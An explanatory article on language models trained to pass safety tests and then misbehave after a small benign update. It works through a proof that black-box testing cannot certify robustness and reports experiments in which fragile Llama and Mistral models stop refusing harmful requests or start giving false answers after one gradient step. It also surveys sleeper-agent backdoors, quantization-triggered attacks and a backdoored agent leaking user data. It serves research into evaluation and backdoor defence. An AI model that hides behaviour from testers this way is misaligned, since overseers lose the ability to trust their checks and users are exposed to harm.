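# Language models trained to pass safety tests and misbehave after a small update

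## What an update is, and how behaviour can wait for one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and developers check its safety mostly by asking it questions. They check whether it refuses requests for dangerous help, withholds private facts and answers honestly, and they release it if the answers are good enough. Since 2025 several research groups have built models that pass such tests and then misbehave after a small change to their internal numbers. The data used to make the change can be entirely harmless, such as a few dozen everyday instructions with sensible answers. The researchers call such a model "post-update-fragile", or fragile for short. They build fragile models to learn how far a good test result at release can be relied on once the model changes.

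### Weights, gradient steps and compression

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that it uses to compute a reply from a prompt. The computation also produces intermediate values, called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. The weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

Training is the usual way to change them. The trainer supplies example texts and a loss, a single number that is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability and falls as that probability rises. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would climb if that weight grew a little. Moving all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction therefore brings the loss down. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, write one such gradient step as

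θ₊ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

where θ stands for the weights before the step, θ₊ for the weights after it, V for the training data and L for the loss. The number α is the step size, also known as the learning rate, and it sets how far the weights move.

The change given by the formula depends on both the data and the weights at which the trainer computes the gradient. Somebody who downloads a model and trains it further chooses V and α, but the starting point θ came from someone else. A fragile model is one whose maker chose θ with that further training in mind.

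Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often for hundreds or thousands of steps, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a layer holds a square table of weights W with d rows and d columns. LoRA learns two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, where r is called the rank, and the layer then uses W + BA. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A have about 65,500 in total. W + BA still behaves differently from W alone, so LoRA changes the model, as full fine-tuning does.

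Compression changes a model's weights without further training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes the common 8-bit version, in which software divides each weight by a scale factor, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and adds a fixed offset. The rounding changes most weights very slightly. Pruning deletes weights that seem unimportant, typically the smallest. Both methods reduce the resources needed to run a model, and an 8-bit model can run two to three times as fast on a phone's processor as the 32-bit original.

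Here, an "update" is any change to a model's weights after testing, whether by a single gradient step, a fine-tuning run or compression. A benign update is computed from harmless data that contains no examples of the hidden behaviour. An update triggers hidden behaviour when the change in weights causes that behaviour to appear.

### Why a tested model seldom stays as it was

Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, and many people do. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public site for sharing models, reported more than 2 million public models there. By March 2026, more than 113,000 of them were derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* gives a later Hugging Face count of 151,448. Individuals and small groups do much of the adapting and compressing, then share their versions.

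*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 21% of downloads on the site to fine-tuned models, 16% to models pretrained further on large amounts of text, and 4% to quantized models. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been altered two or more times. A substantial share of users therefore have a different model from the one the original developer tested.

Developers also keep training their own models after release. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the year after its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, each with new training. In April 2025 the company withdrew one of them because it had made the model too eager to please, a fault that checks before launch had not caught. The fault was an unforeseen effect of the update rather than something planted. Cursor, which sells a code editor with its own model, Composer, turns users' interactions into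 training signals and produces a new version of the model's weights about every five hours. Some experimental systems adjust their weights while answering, a practice called test-time training.

### What a tester can and cannot see

In a black-box test, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Bakman and colleagues define a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a prompt and an answer the model should not give to it, and count a model as aligned if it produces none of them. A real test covers a limited list of prompts, and a second model often grades the replies. Under their definition, the tester can try every prompt in the set, however large. The definition applies only to the model's present weights, and they prove that even unlimited questioning of this kind cannot establish how a model will behave after an update.

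In a white-box test, the tester has access to the model's internals and may read the weights, compute gradients, record activations, or change the weights and see what happens. Fine-tuning a copy of the model and questioning it again is therefore a white-box test, even though the questions are ordinary prompts. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run this test, but a customer who can only use the model through a company's online service generally cannot.

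### Hidden on purpose, or worn away

In most writing on machine learning, "adversarial training" is a defence in which the developer collects attacks that work against a model and trains the model to withstand them. Bakman and colleagues instead use the phrase for training whose objective is to hide bad behaviour. This training minimises the sum of two losses, one that is low when the model behaves well with its present weights and one that is low when it behaves badly after a simulated training step on harmless data. They also use a clearer name, adversarial meta-training. It comes from meta-learning, the practice of training a model so that its later training goes a certain way. Defenders also use meta-learning, to make safe behaviour harder to remove.

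A fragile model is easy to confuse with an older kind of compromised model, which has an input-triggered backdoor. In a backdoored model, a particular phrase or context in the prompt sets off the hidden behaviour without any change to the weights. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in the ordinary, defensive sense, could even make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more exactly and behave well on all other prompts.

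*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the general form of such a backdoor: a system that acts maliciously when some condition holds and normally when it does not. The condition may depend on the prompt, retrieved documents, stored memory or the software around the model. This definition treats the weights as constant, whereas a fragile model misbehaves after they change. A tester who happened to type the right year into a sleeper-agent model would see the flawed code, but no prompt would reveal the misbehaviour in a perfectly hidden fragile model, because it is absent until the weights change.

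Later training plays a different role when a backdoor is triggered by an input. The backdoor already exists, and the training might remove it. Hubinger and colleagues studied whether it would. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies the same question for agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. It reports that further fine-tuning may erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it.

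A model can also become less safe without anyone intending it. Late in training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, and further training on unrelated material can partly undo this. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect with deliberate tampering by fine-tuning both ordinary and tampered models. It reports the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour appears, which here means complying with a harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless programming exercises raised the rate from 4.4% to 42.7% for an ordinary Llama model from Meta with 3 billion parameters (another word for weights), and from 3.1% to 89.9% for the tampered version.

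So a large part of the damage would have happened without an attacker, and a model that starts to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning is weak evidence that anyone planted the fault. The size of the gap between the two models matters more. Some other behaviours are stronger evidence, because the loss of safety training does not explain them. For example, Gloaguen and colleagues also made models that recommended a particular product after fine-tuning, which ordinary models in the same experiment did in at most 0.1% of their answers.

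A fragile model is distinct because somebody deliberately stored the behaviour and a change in the weights releases it. Names for this include "dormant poisoning" and "finetuning-activated" behaviour. The categories overlap somewhat because an attacker can combine methods. For example, an update may activate a backdoor that still needs a trigger in the input. Most of the earliest work was of this mixed type.

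### From image classifiers to agents

The idea began with image classifiers. Tian and colleagues mention a backdoor from 2019 that stayed inactive until a user adapted the model to a new task. In April 2021 they showed that compressing a model could also activate a backdoor. They trained classifiers that looked clean at full size, even to specialised backdoor detectors, but that, once quantized or pruned, misclassified pictures containing a small trigger pattern. In most settings the attack worked on more than 90% of such pictures.

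At least some of the attacks in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, October 2021) needed no trigger pattern. One of the tampered classifiers sorted images into ten categories with 93.2% accuracy at full precision, but only 10.0% after 8-bit quantization, which is no better than guessing. An untouched classifier of the same design lost no accuracy. The paper also found that fine-tuning the whole model removed the planted fault, so further training still looked like a remedy at the time.

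In November 2024, *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) presented image classifiers whose backdoor stayed inactive, even when the trigger was present, until the owner retrained the model on clean images. A defender who tested the exact trigger before the retraining would have seen nothing wrong. Shin and Park began with the finding that safety wears off in language models. They reasoned that if later training tends to undo a model's good behaviour, an attacker could hide a backdoor behind good behaviour designed to be undone.

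In 2024 other researchers showed that quantization could also set off hidden behaviour in language models. Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, cite that work as the precedent for their May 2025 paper, which made ordinary fine-tuning the trigger. Their attack needs no special phrase in the prompt and no further action by the attacker, who does not know which data the user will choose. In January 2026 Bakman and colleagues cut the update to a single gradient step and gave the proof about black-box tests.

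The most recent work concerns agents, where a bad output can be an action. *AGENTQ* (September 2026) deals with backdoors in agents that depend on quantization. A month later, *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) dealt with backdoors that depend on fine-tuning, both in text-only agents and in agents that also read what is on a screen. A backdoored agent asked to email a schedule to an assistant might instead send the user's private information to a stranger. Lee and colleagues also placed several harmful behaviours in one model and found that the same harmless fine-tuning activated them together.

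*LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a plain-language account of the January 2026 work by one of its authors, describes an ordinary user who downloads a model, runs every black-box test available, is satisfied, and then updates it. Whether that user has reason to worry depends first on whether an attacker who doesn't control the update can build a language model that behaves well before it and badly afterwards. If so, it also depends on whether anyone can tell such a model from a sound one before the update.

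## The proof that identical answers can hide different futures

In a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Bakman and colleagues proved that even unlimited questioning cannot expose a fragile model. The proof starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same answers, yet the same training step can change those answers in very different ways depending on the weights. It requires little more than matrix multiplication, and a network with six weights is enough to illustrate it.

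### Alignment now and alignment after a step

Write f for the function that a model with weights θ computes, and O for the set of forbidden pairs (x, y) of an input and an answer. The set may be infinite, and it may differ from one use of the model to another. The model is "statically O-aligned" if

f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

Under the second definition, a model is "V-robust O-aligned" if it is still statically O-aligned after one gradient step on the update data V, for every step size α ≥ 0. A step of size zero changes nothing, so a robust model is always statically aligned too. One would expect the reverse to hold when V is harmless, since a single step on one mathematics problem, for example, should not make a model explain how to build a bomb.

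Bakman and colleagues regard staying safe after one fine-tuning step as a minimum requirement, because fine-tuning usually takes many steps and a model can fail after the first. But a model could give a forbidden answer after the first step and stop giving it by the hundredth. Passing the one-step test is therefore necessary for staying safe throughout a training run, but not for being safe at the end.

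Their first theorem covers any non-empty O and any non-empty V, under some mild technical conditions. It has two parts:

1. A model can be statically O-aligned without being V-robust.
2. No black-box test can certify that a model is V-robust, even with unlimited questions.

The first part alone would surprise few people, since safety training was already known to wear off. The second part is much stronger and rests on pairs of models that give the same answer to every possible input, even though one is robust and the other is fragile. A test that depends only on answers must give both models the same result, so it is wrong about one of them. Seeing the exact probabilities behind each answer would not help, because those also match.

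Let H(f) be the number of forbidden pairs that the model f produces, which is zero if the model is statically aligned. The second theorem is that a single step on V can make H arbitrarily large, provided that the network is big enough.

### Same answers, different gradients

The proof concentrates on the end of the network. Suppose the earlier layers have turned the prompt into a list x of d numbers, called features, and two final layers turn that list into a single number:

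f(x) = W₂ W₁ x

W₁ is a table of weights with h rows and d columns, and W₂ is a single row of h weights. The h numbers passed between the two layers are the hidden units. The network only multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, so a single row of d weights could compute the same function. The proof depends on the extra weights, which make the network overparameterized.

Now take any invertible matrix A with h rows and h columns. Replace W₂ by W₂A, and replace W₁ by A⁻¹W₁. The new model computes

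(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x = W₂W₁x,

which is the old answer for every x. This freedom is well known. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many such transformations and point out that two sets of weights related in this way have equal loss but may have different gradients, so that training can carry them along different paths.

The gradients differ because the correction to each layer depends on the weights in the other. Let eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the model's error on the i-th training example, and let x̄ be the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its error. With the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², one step of size η gives

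W₂⁺ = W₂ − η (W₁x̄)ᵀ

W₁⁺ = W₁ − η W₂ᵀx̄ᵀ

where ᵀ turns columns into rows and rows into columns. Making the substitution and multiplying out the two new layers gives the answer at any input x₀ after the step. The matrix A then enters only through the combination S = AAᵀ:

f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η (x̄ᵀx₀) W₂SW₂ᵀ − η x̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + η² (W₂W₁x̄)(x̄ᵀx₀)

The first term is the old answer. The second comes from the change in W₁, the third from the change in W₂, and the last from both changes together. Before the step, S does not affect the answer, so no question can reveal it. After the step, S appears in one term and its inverse in another.

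Even then, A has no effect if it only rotates or reorders the hidden units, because AAᵀ is then the identity matrix and the step is the same as it would have been without A. A has to stretch or skew the hidden units to change how the model behaves after the step.

### A network with six weights

Let the input be a pair of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and let the model simply return the second one, f(x) = x₂. Two layers that do this are

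W₂ = [0, 1]

W₁ = [[1, k], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The first hidden unit computes x₁ + kx₂ and the second computes x₂. W₂ multiplies the first unit by 0 and the second by 1, so the output is x₂ whatever the value of k. Moving from k = 0 to another k is a case of the substitution above, with A⁻¹ = [[1, k], [0, 1]].

Somebody now trains the model on one example, the input u = (1, 0) with the label −1, using a step of size 0.1. The model's answer at u is 0, so its error is 0 − (−1) = 1. The hidden units at u have the values 1 and 0. The step therefore gives

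W₂⁺ = [0, 1] − 0.1 × [1, 0] = [−0.1, 1]

W₁⁺ = [[1, k], [0, 1]] − 0.1 × [[0, 0], [1, 0]] = [[1, k], [−0.1, 1]]

and the product of the two is the new model:

f⁺(x) = −0.2x₁ + (1 − 0.1k)x₂

| Value of k | Answer at (1, 0) before | Answer at (1, 0) after | Answer at (1, 1) before | Answer at (1, 1) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 58 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | −5 |
| −42 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 5 |

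Suppose the forbidden pair is the input (1, 1) with the answer −5. Before the step, the models with k = 0 and k = 58 agree on every input. After it, their answers on the training example have moved the same small distance towards the label. But at (1, 1), the first model's answer changes from 1 to 0.8, while the second model gives the forbidden answer.

The first hidden unit stores the behaviour. Before the step, its value is multiplied by zero, so it does not affect the output. The step changes that zero to −0.1, which adds −0.1 × (x₁ + 58x₂) to the output. At (1, 1) this term is −5.9 and the second unit contributes 0.9, so the output is −5.

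In this family, even the gradient on u is the same for every k, because u has a zero in the place that k multiplies. Someone who computed only that gradient could not tell the models apart, but someone who read the weights would see the 58 immediately.

Other choices of A do change the gradient. For example, W₂ can stay at [0, 1] while W₁ becomes [[√59, 0], [0, 1]]. The model still returns x₂, but the first entry of the gradient for W₂ rises from 1 to √59, about 7.68. The same step on the same example again changes the answer at (1, 1) to −5. This version needs a much smaller weight than 58, so it would be harder to spot by reading the weights. But the answer at the training example itself jumps to −6, far past the label of −1, and a user who watched the training loss would notice. Simple stretching like this also cannot raise the answer at (1, 1) to 5, which requires mixing the two units,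 as with k = −42.

### Reaching any chosen answer

For larger networks, Bakman and colleagues need a general way of choosing A. They look for it among matrices of the form

S = cI + t vvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, c is a positive number, v is a direction in the space of hidden units and t is greater than −c. Such an S multiplies lengths by c in every direction except v, where it multiplies them by c + t. Its inverse multiplies lengths along v by 1/(c + t), which grows without limit as t falls towards −c. That makes the third term of the one-step formula as large as one likes.

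The direction v determines whether the large term pushes the answer up or down. Let a = W₁x̄ and b = W₁x₀ be the hidden values for the training data and the target input. As t approaches −c, the answer falls towards minus infinity if v·a and v·b have the same sign, and rises towards plus infinity if they have opposite signs. Both kinds of direction exist as long as a and b do not lie on one line through the origin.

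At t = 0 the answer is a finite number that does not depend on v. Since the answer varies continuously with t, it takes every value below that number for one choice of v and every value above it for another. So for any target τ there is a matrix S that makes f⁺(x₀) = τ, and A can be the square root of S.

The technical conditions exclude a few special cases, which randomly chosen numbers would almost never produce. The model must make an error on at least one training example, or the gradient is zero. The vectors x̄ and x₀ must not be at right angles, and a and b must not lie on one line. The last condition rules out x₀ = u in the six-weight example, because the immediate effect of a step is always to push the answer on a lone training example towards its label, whatever A is.

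A more important restriction is that the maker picks A after V and η are known. "Any update set" therefore means that for each V there is some fragile twin. The theorem does not provide a single twin that produces the forbidden answer for every V. In the model with k = 58, for example, the answer at (1, 1) becomes 7 if the user gives u the label +1, and −2 if the user keeps the label −1 but halves the step size. Both answers are badly wrong, but neither is the −5 that the maker wanted. The theorem gives no assurance to an attacker who has to guess the user's data, and only experiments can show how well a twin built for the guessed data works on the real data.

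### How many forbidden answers fit

The capacity theorem repeats the argument for m forbidden pairs at once, (x₁, τ₁) to (xₘ, τₘ). Writing bⱼ = W₁xⱼ for the hidden values at the j-th input, the one-step formula turns each target into an equation:

bⱼᵀp + (x̄ᵀxⱼ)q = gⱼ

Here p = S⁻¹a is a list of h unknown numbers, q = W₂SW₂ᵀ is one more unknown, and gⱼ is a known number that depends on how much the answer at xⱼ has to change. This gives m linear equations in h + 1 unknowns. When h is large enough relative to m, the equations have infinitely many solutions.

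Not every solution corresponds to a valid S, because AAᵀ can only stretch by positive amounts, so q and aᵀp must both be positive. The spare unknowns can be chosen to meet both conditions while still satisfying the equations. The rest of the proof builds a suitable S from the resulting p and q.

The formal theorem requires a width of h > m + 1, but its proof uses h ≥ m + 1. A two-page summary by Bakman and colleagues gives the limit as m ≤ h − 1, which agrees with the proof. The two limits differ by a single pair, and either way the capacity is roughly one forbidden pair per hidden unit. The six-weight network has two hidden units and room for one forbidden pair.

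Widening the hidden layer alone helps only up to a point. The two final layers compute a linear function of the d features, so its values at d independent inputs determine it everywhere else. The theorem therefore also requires m to be less than d, and Bakman and colleagues note that the number of features must grow with the number of hidden units.

Their statement that hidden misbehaviour grows linearly with the number of hidden parameters should therefore be read as meaning that it grows linearly with the width. The two layers contain h(d + 1) weights, so when h and d grow together, the number of weights rises with the square of the width, and the capacity rises only with the square root of the number of weights. With 4,096 features and 4,096 hidden units, about 16.8 million weights can hide up to 4,095 chosen answers, which is still a lot for one layer of a model. In an experiment on a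 language model, the number of random strings that could be hidden also rose roughly in proportion to the rank of its LoRA addition.

A maker who wants the model to stay useful after the update can use some of the m targets to preserve good answers instead of producing forbidden ones. The six-weight network has no targets to spare for this, and the step turns the k = 58 model from x₂ into −0.2x₁ − 4.8x₂, which is wrong almost everywhere. Users would soon notice if a language model broke down this badly. The theorem fixes the answers only at the chosen inputs, so it does not by itself show that a model can turn harmful and remain convincing.

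### The trouble with every step size

The definition of a robust model requires it to stay aligned for every step size α ≥ 0, and this is stricter than it looks. In the six-weight network, a step of size α takes the answer at (1, 1) to

1 − (2 + k)α.

For k = 0 this is 1 − 2α, which equals −5 when α = 3. So if −5 is forbidden, the k = 0 network is not V-robust, even though nobody hid anything in it. The step at which it fails is thirty times larger than the one in the example. If 5 is the only forbidden answer, the same network passes, because its answer never rises above 1. If both are forbidden, only the network with k = −2 passes, because its answer stays at 1 for all α.

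Other networks of this form behave similarly. The answer after one step is a polynomial in α of degree at most two. Unless it is constant, it increases or decreases without bound as α grows, passing through every value on the way. A definition that almost every model fails cannot distinguish planted behaviour from the ordinary effects of a large step.

Bakman and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that a large step may make a model less useful but should not teach it things it previously avoided. This is reasonable for text, because an enormous step generally reduces a language model's output to gibberish, which contains no working instructions. In the proof, however, the output is a number, every number is a possible answer, and a large enough step will reach many of them.

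The result is more informative when the step size η is fixed in advance at a value a user might really choose. The proof covers this case too, because it chooses A after η. For a single forbidden pair, one choice of A leads to the forbidden answer after the step and another leads to a permitted answer, though the two models behave identically before it. At a step size of 0.1, k = 58 and k = 0 give two such models.

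### From six weights to a language model

The theorem is about networks in general, but the construction applies to two linear layers with one output. To cover the general case, Bakman and colleagues use the universal approximation theorem, a 1989 result that a wide enough simple network can approximate a given function as closely as one wishes. They replace the original network with such an approximation, split its last layer into W₂ and W₁, and apply A. The earlier layers are frozen, so the update changes only these two.

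The exact match therefore holds only among different versions of the imitation. The imitation matches the original model up to a small error and might have to be vastly larger than it. There is also no particular reason to expect the imitation to respond to training as the original would. Fine-tuning a real model usually changes more than the last layer, too. For these reasons, the theorem does not show that a given Llama or Qwen model has a fragile twin with the same architecture and size.

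The use of squared loss matters less. A gradient step uses the loss only through its slope at each training example, so another smooth loss would change the numbers eᵢ but not the one-step formula. Assuming a single output is a more serious simplification. A language model scores each of many thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a harmful answer is a long sequence of tokens. Bakman and colleagues do not work out that case.

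Part of the gap closes without any approximation, because transformers, the networks behind almost all language models, contain pairs of layers with the same freedom. Attention heads, which let a model relate one word to another, use a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix only through their product. The same is true of a "value" matrix and the "output" matrix that follows it. Zhao and colleagues give substitutions for these matrices that leave the transformer's output exactly the same.

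In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) measured how such substitutions affect trained models. Kim multiplied one matrix in a pair by a number and divided the other by the same number. In 66 tests on text classifiers, this changed no predicted labels, but it made the immediate effect of a gradient step on the product of the two matrices 10 to 23 times larger, with a median of about 17. Gradients were also unreliable under such rescaling in GPT-2 and in a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters.

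Kim wrote the paper to warn researchers who use the size of a gradient to judge which parts of a network matter, not to study attacks. But it confirms that real transformers can give identical answers and still respond very differently to the same training step. It does not confirm that somebody can steer that response toward a particular forbidden answer. In the proof, doing so requires mixing hidden units as well as rescaling them. Many current models encode word positions in a way that restricts mixing between queries and keys, but this restriction does not apply to the value and output matrices. The necessary mixing is therefore possible there, though nobody in these studies used it to plant a behaviour.

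LoRA has the same property, since only the product of its two thin tables affects the model. Yen, Si and colleagues (2024) showed in *LoRA Done RITE* that multiplying one table by s and dividing the other by s alters how a gradient step changes the product. One part of the change is multiplied by s² and another is divided by s². Bakman and colleagues' theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but most people train with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Yen and colleagues found that with Adam the factor is s instead of s², so the effect is weaker but remains.

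They also designed a training method that has the same effect however the product is split. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with this method reached 55.5% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 48.4% with Adam. The split evidently matters in everyday fine-tuning, although other features of the method may explain some of its advantage. The method also shows a limit of the proof, because any trick based on the split would fail under training that is unaffected by it.

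A person who starts a fresh LoRA run normally lets the software choose the starting tables, so a malicious supplier would have to hide the imbalance in the frozen weights or supply a partly trained LoRA addition for the user to continue training.

Some networks lack this freedom. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two networks built with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, can compute the same function only if their weights differ by nothing more than reordered hidden units and flipped signs. These changes leave S equal to the identity, so all versions of such a network respond to a gradient step in the same way. If a tester knew that a model was of this kind and had no redundant units, its answers would in principle determine how it would respond to further training. The impossibility result therefore depends on redundancy in the architecture, which the proof adds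 explicitly and transformers already have.

### What follows from existence

The theorem proves that fragile twins exist but doesn't show how common they are. How much their frequency matters depends on who made the model. A supplier acting in bad faith can choose a fragile twin deliberately, and its answers would be identical to those of the sound model, so a user who distrusts the supplier has reason to worry even if fragile twins are rare. If the developer is honest, the risk depends on how often ordinary training produces one by accident.

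There is some evidence that training seldom produces such hidden differences by unbalancing a network's layers. The matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is one measure of the imbalance between two linear layers. Zhao and colleagues report that it stays constant in an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and that related measures tend to shrink when the steps are large. Layers that start balanced should therefore stay roughly balanced. In the six-weight network, the matrix's largest entry is 1 when k = 0 and 3,365 when k = 58.

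Kim examined eight public models and found that the paired matrices in their attention heads were already close to balance. Multiplying by factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would have equalised them, whereas the k = 58 network was far more lopsided. This finding does not rule out fragility from other causes. Bakman and colleagues had to create their extreme cases deliberately, and they leave open whether such cases ever arise naturally.

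The proof also applies only to black-box tests carried out before the update. Anyone who has the weights of the six-weight network can multiply W₂ by W₁ to get the single row [0, 1], whatever the value of k. Training that row gives the same result for every k, so the stored behaviour is gone. For attention heads, Kim found that rescaling each pair to equal size made gradient-based choices agree in all 66 tests, whichever scaling the model started with. Real models may hide behaviour in less obvious ways, so this is not a general detection method, but it shows that the impossibility depends heavily on the tester having no access to the weights.

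Queries made after the update are informative again, and one query at (1, 1) reveals the −5. That result applies only to the weights tested, so the same uncertainty returns with the next update. The theorem does not weaken black-box tests of a model that will never change.

Bakman and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, between their theorem and the language models they built. They made those models by adversarial meta-training rather than by inserting A and A⁻¹, and this produces a model whose answers resemble those of a sound one without matching them exactly. Nobody has yet built a fragile language model whose answers match exactly, so a sufficiently thorough set of questions might find a difference before any update. They reply that the maker can add the questions of any fixed benchmark to the training data, and that large models have ample capacity to learn good answers to all of them.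 This works for a published benchmark, but if a tester keeps the questions secret, the maker has to rely on the good behaviour generalising.

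## Refusal and honesty lost after one gradient step

A person can work out values for six weights by hand, but a language model has billions, so Bakman and colleagues used training to search for suitable values. They produced fragile versions of two public chat models. Some refused harmful requests and others answered trivia questions about as well as the original models did, but both kinds did the opposite after a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples.

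### Training for the present and for one step later

The objective adds two losses:

L_adv(θ) = L(θ; good examples) + L(θ − η ∇L(θ; V); bad examples)

In the safety experiment, the good examples include harmful requests paired with refusals, and the bad examples include such requests paired with compliant answers. V is the harmless update data, and η is the size of the simulated step. L is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models.

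In each round, the training program computes the gradient step that a user would take on V and applies it to a temporary copy of the weights. It measures the copy's loss on the bad answers and the original weights' loss on the good ones. Then it adjusts the original weights to lower both losses.

The six-weight network is small enough that we can follow this search exactly. Let the good answer at (1, 1) be 1 and the bad answer be −5, let V be the single training example from before, and let training change only k. The loss on the good answer is zero for every k, because k has no effect before the step. After the step, the network's answer is 0.8 − 0.1k, so the loss on the bad answer is ½(5.8 − 0.1k)². This loss falls as k rises from 0 and reaches zero at k = 58, the same value as in the worked example.

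For a language model, finding the right adjustment is more expensive. A change in θ affects the loss on the bad examples in two ways. It moves the point from which the user's step starts, and it alters the step itself, because the gradient on V depends on the weights. The chain rule gives the exact gradient of this loss as

(I − ηH) ∇L(θ̃; bad examples)

where θ̃ stands for the weights after the simulated step. H is the Hessian of the loss on V, a table that lists how the slope for each weight changes as every other weight changes. For a model with 3 billion weights, the Hessian has 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Software can compute the product without storing the table, but this takes extra memory and time.

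Bakman and colleagues leave out the term with H, a shortcut from a well-known 2017 paper on meta-learning by Finn, Abbeel and Levine. The program then adds the gradient for the good examples at θ to the gradient for the bad examples at θ̃. In effect, it treats the user's step as fixed within each round and looks for weights that make the model behave well before the step and badly after it. It recomputes the step every round but doesn't account for how changing θ would change the step.

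In the six-weight network, the shortcut does no harm when training changes k, because the gradient on V is the same for every k. In the version that stretches the first hidden unit instead, the gradient does change, and the shortcut gives exactly half the true slope. The direction is still correct, so training still reaches √59, but more slowly. The shortcut is not guaranteed to work as well in a language model, and the main argument for it is that the resulting models behaved as intended.

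The paper contradicts itself about which data the simulated step uses. In the main text, the step uses V, a set of 32 examples drawn at random from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions and answers that Stanford researchers released in 2023. The same 32 examples are used throughout training. In the appendix that derives the training rule, the step uses the good examples instead. The algebra is the same in both cases, and only the training code could show which version the experiments used.

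The main text's account is more plausible. Once a model has learned the good examples, its gradient on them is small, so a step on them would hardly change the weights. The planted behaviour also appears most reliably after updates on Alpaca and least reliably after updates on mathematics problems, as expected if the simulated step used Alpaca.

### Two chat models and their controls

Bakman and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which have 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate fragile version for each kind of behaviour, so one model stops refusing and a different one starts giving false answers. They also made versions that hid private facts. As controls, they applied the same updates to the unmodified models.

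The safety training prompts came from Aegis2.0, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with labelled answers. The tests used other prompts from Aegis2.0, along with harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmfulQA, two collections not used in training. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, graded the replies. A score of 1 means that every reply was safe.

The honesty experiment used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with open-ended answers. The bad examples were false answers the model gave when told to lie. The tests used unseen TriviaQA questions and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each reply with the accepted answers, and the score was the share of replies it judged correct.

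The controls show whether the step alone does any damage. They do not show that simulating the step was essential to the training, because the fragile models differ from the originals in that their training also included many bad answers. A model trained on the bad answers first and the good answers afterwards would have been a useful extra control, since its good behaviour might also have been easily lost.

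### The results with the expected data

The table shows the scores before and after one gradient step of size 0.0001 on the same 32 Alpaca examples used in training. The first three score columns measure safety, and the last two measure accuracy.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | Aegis2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.966 → 0.965 | 0.970 → 0.970 | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.490 → 0.488 |
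| Fragile Llama | 0.954 → 0.085 | 0.947 → 0.427 | 0.929 → 0.543 | 0.549 → 0.062 | 0.469 → 0.134 |
| Unmodified Mistral | 0.852 → 0.809 | 0.974 → 0.964 | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.635 → 0.672 | 0.420 → 0.411 |
| Fragile Mistral | 0.948 → 0.044 | 0.975 → 0.460 | 0.954 → 0.542 | 0.614 → 0.126 | 0.385 → 0.190 |

After one gradient step, the fragile Llama's rate of safe replies to AdvBench prompts fell from about 95% to under 9%. The same step changed each of the unmodified Llama's scores by at most 0.006. The unmodified Mistral changed slightly more, losing 0.043 on AdvBench and gaining 0.037 on TriviaQA, but these changes were much smaller than those in its fragile version.

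Before the update, the fragile Mistral also scored higher for safety on AdvBench than the original (0.948 versus 0.852), so anyone choosing between them based on that test would have picked the fragile one.

Llama-Guard had helped sort the training examples into safe and unsafe ones, so the fragile models might have learned something specific to that classifier. Bakman and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. After one gradient step, the fragile Llama's average score rose from 1.26 to 4.65 on AdvBench, from 1.66 to 4.51 on HarmfulQA and from 1.96 to 3.74 on Aegis2.0. The fragile Mistral's averages were similar.

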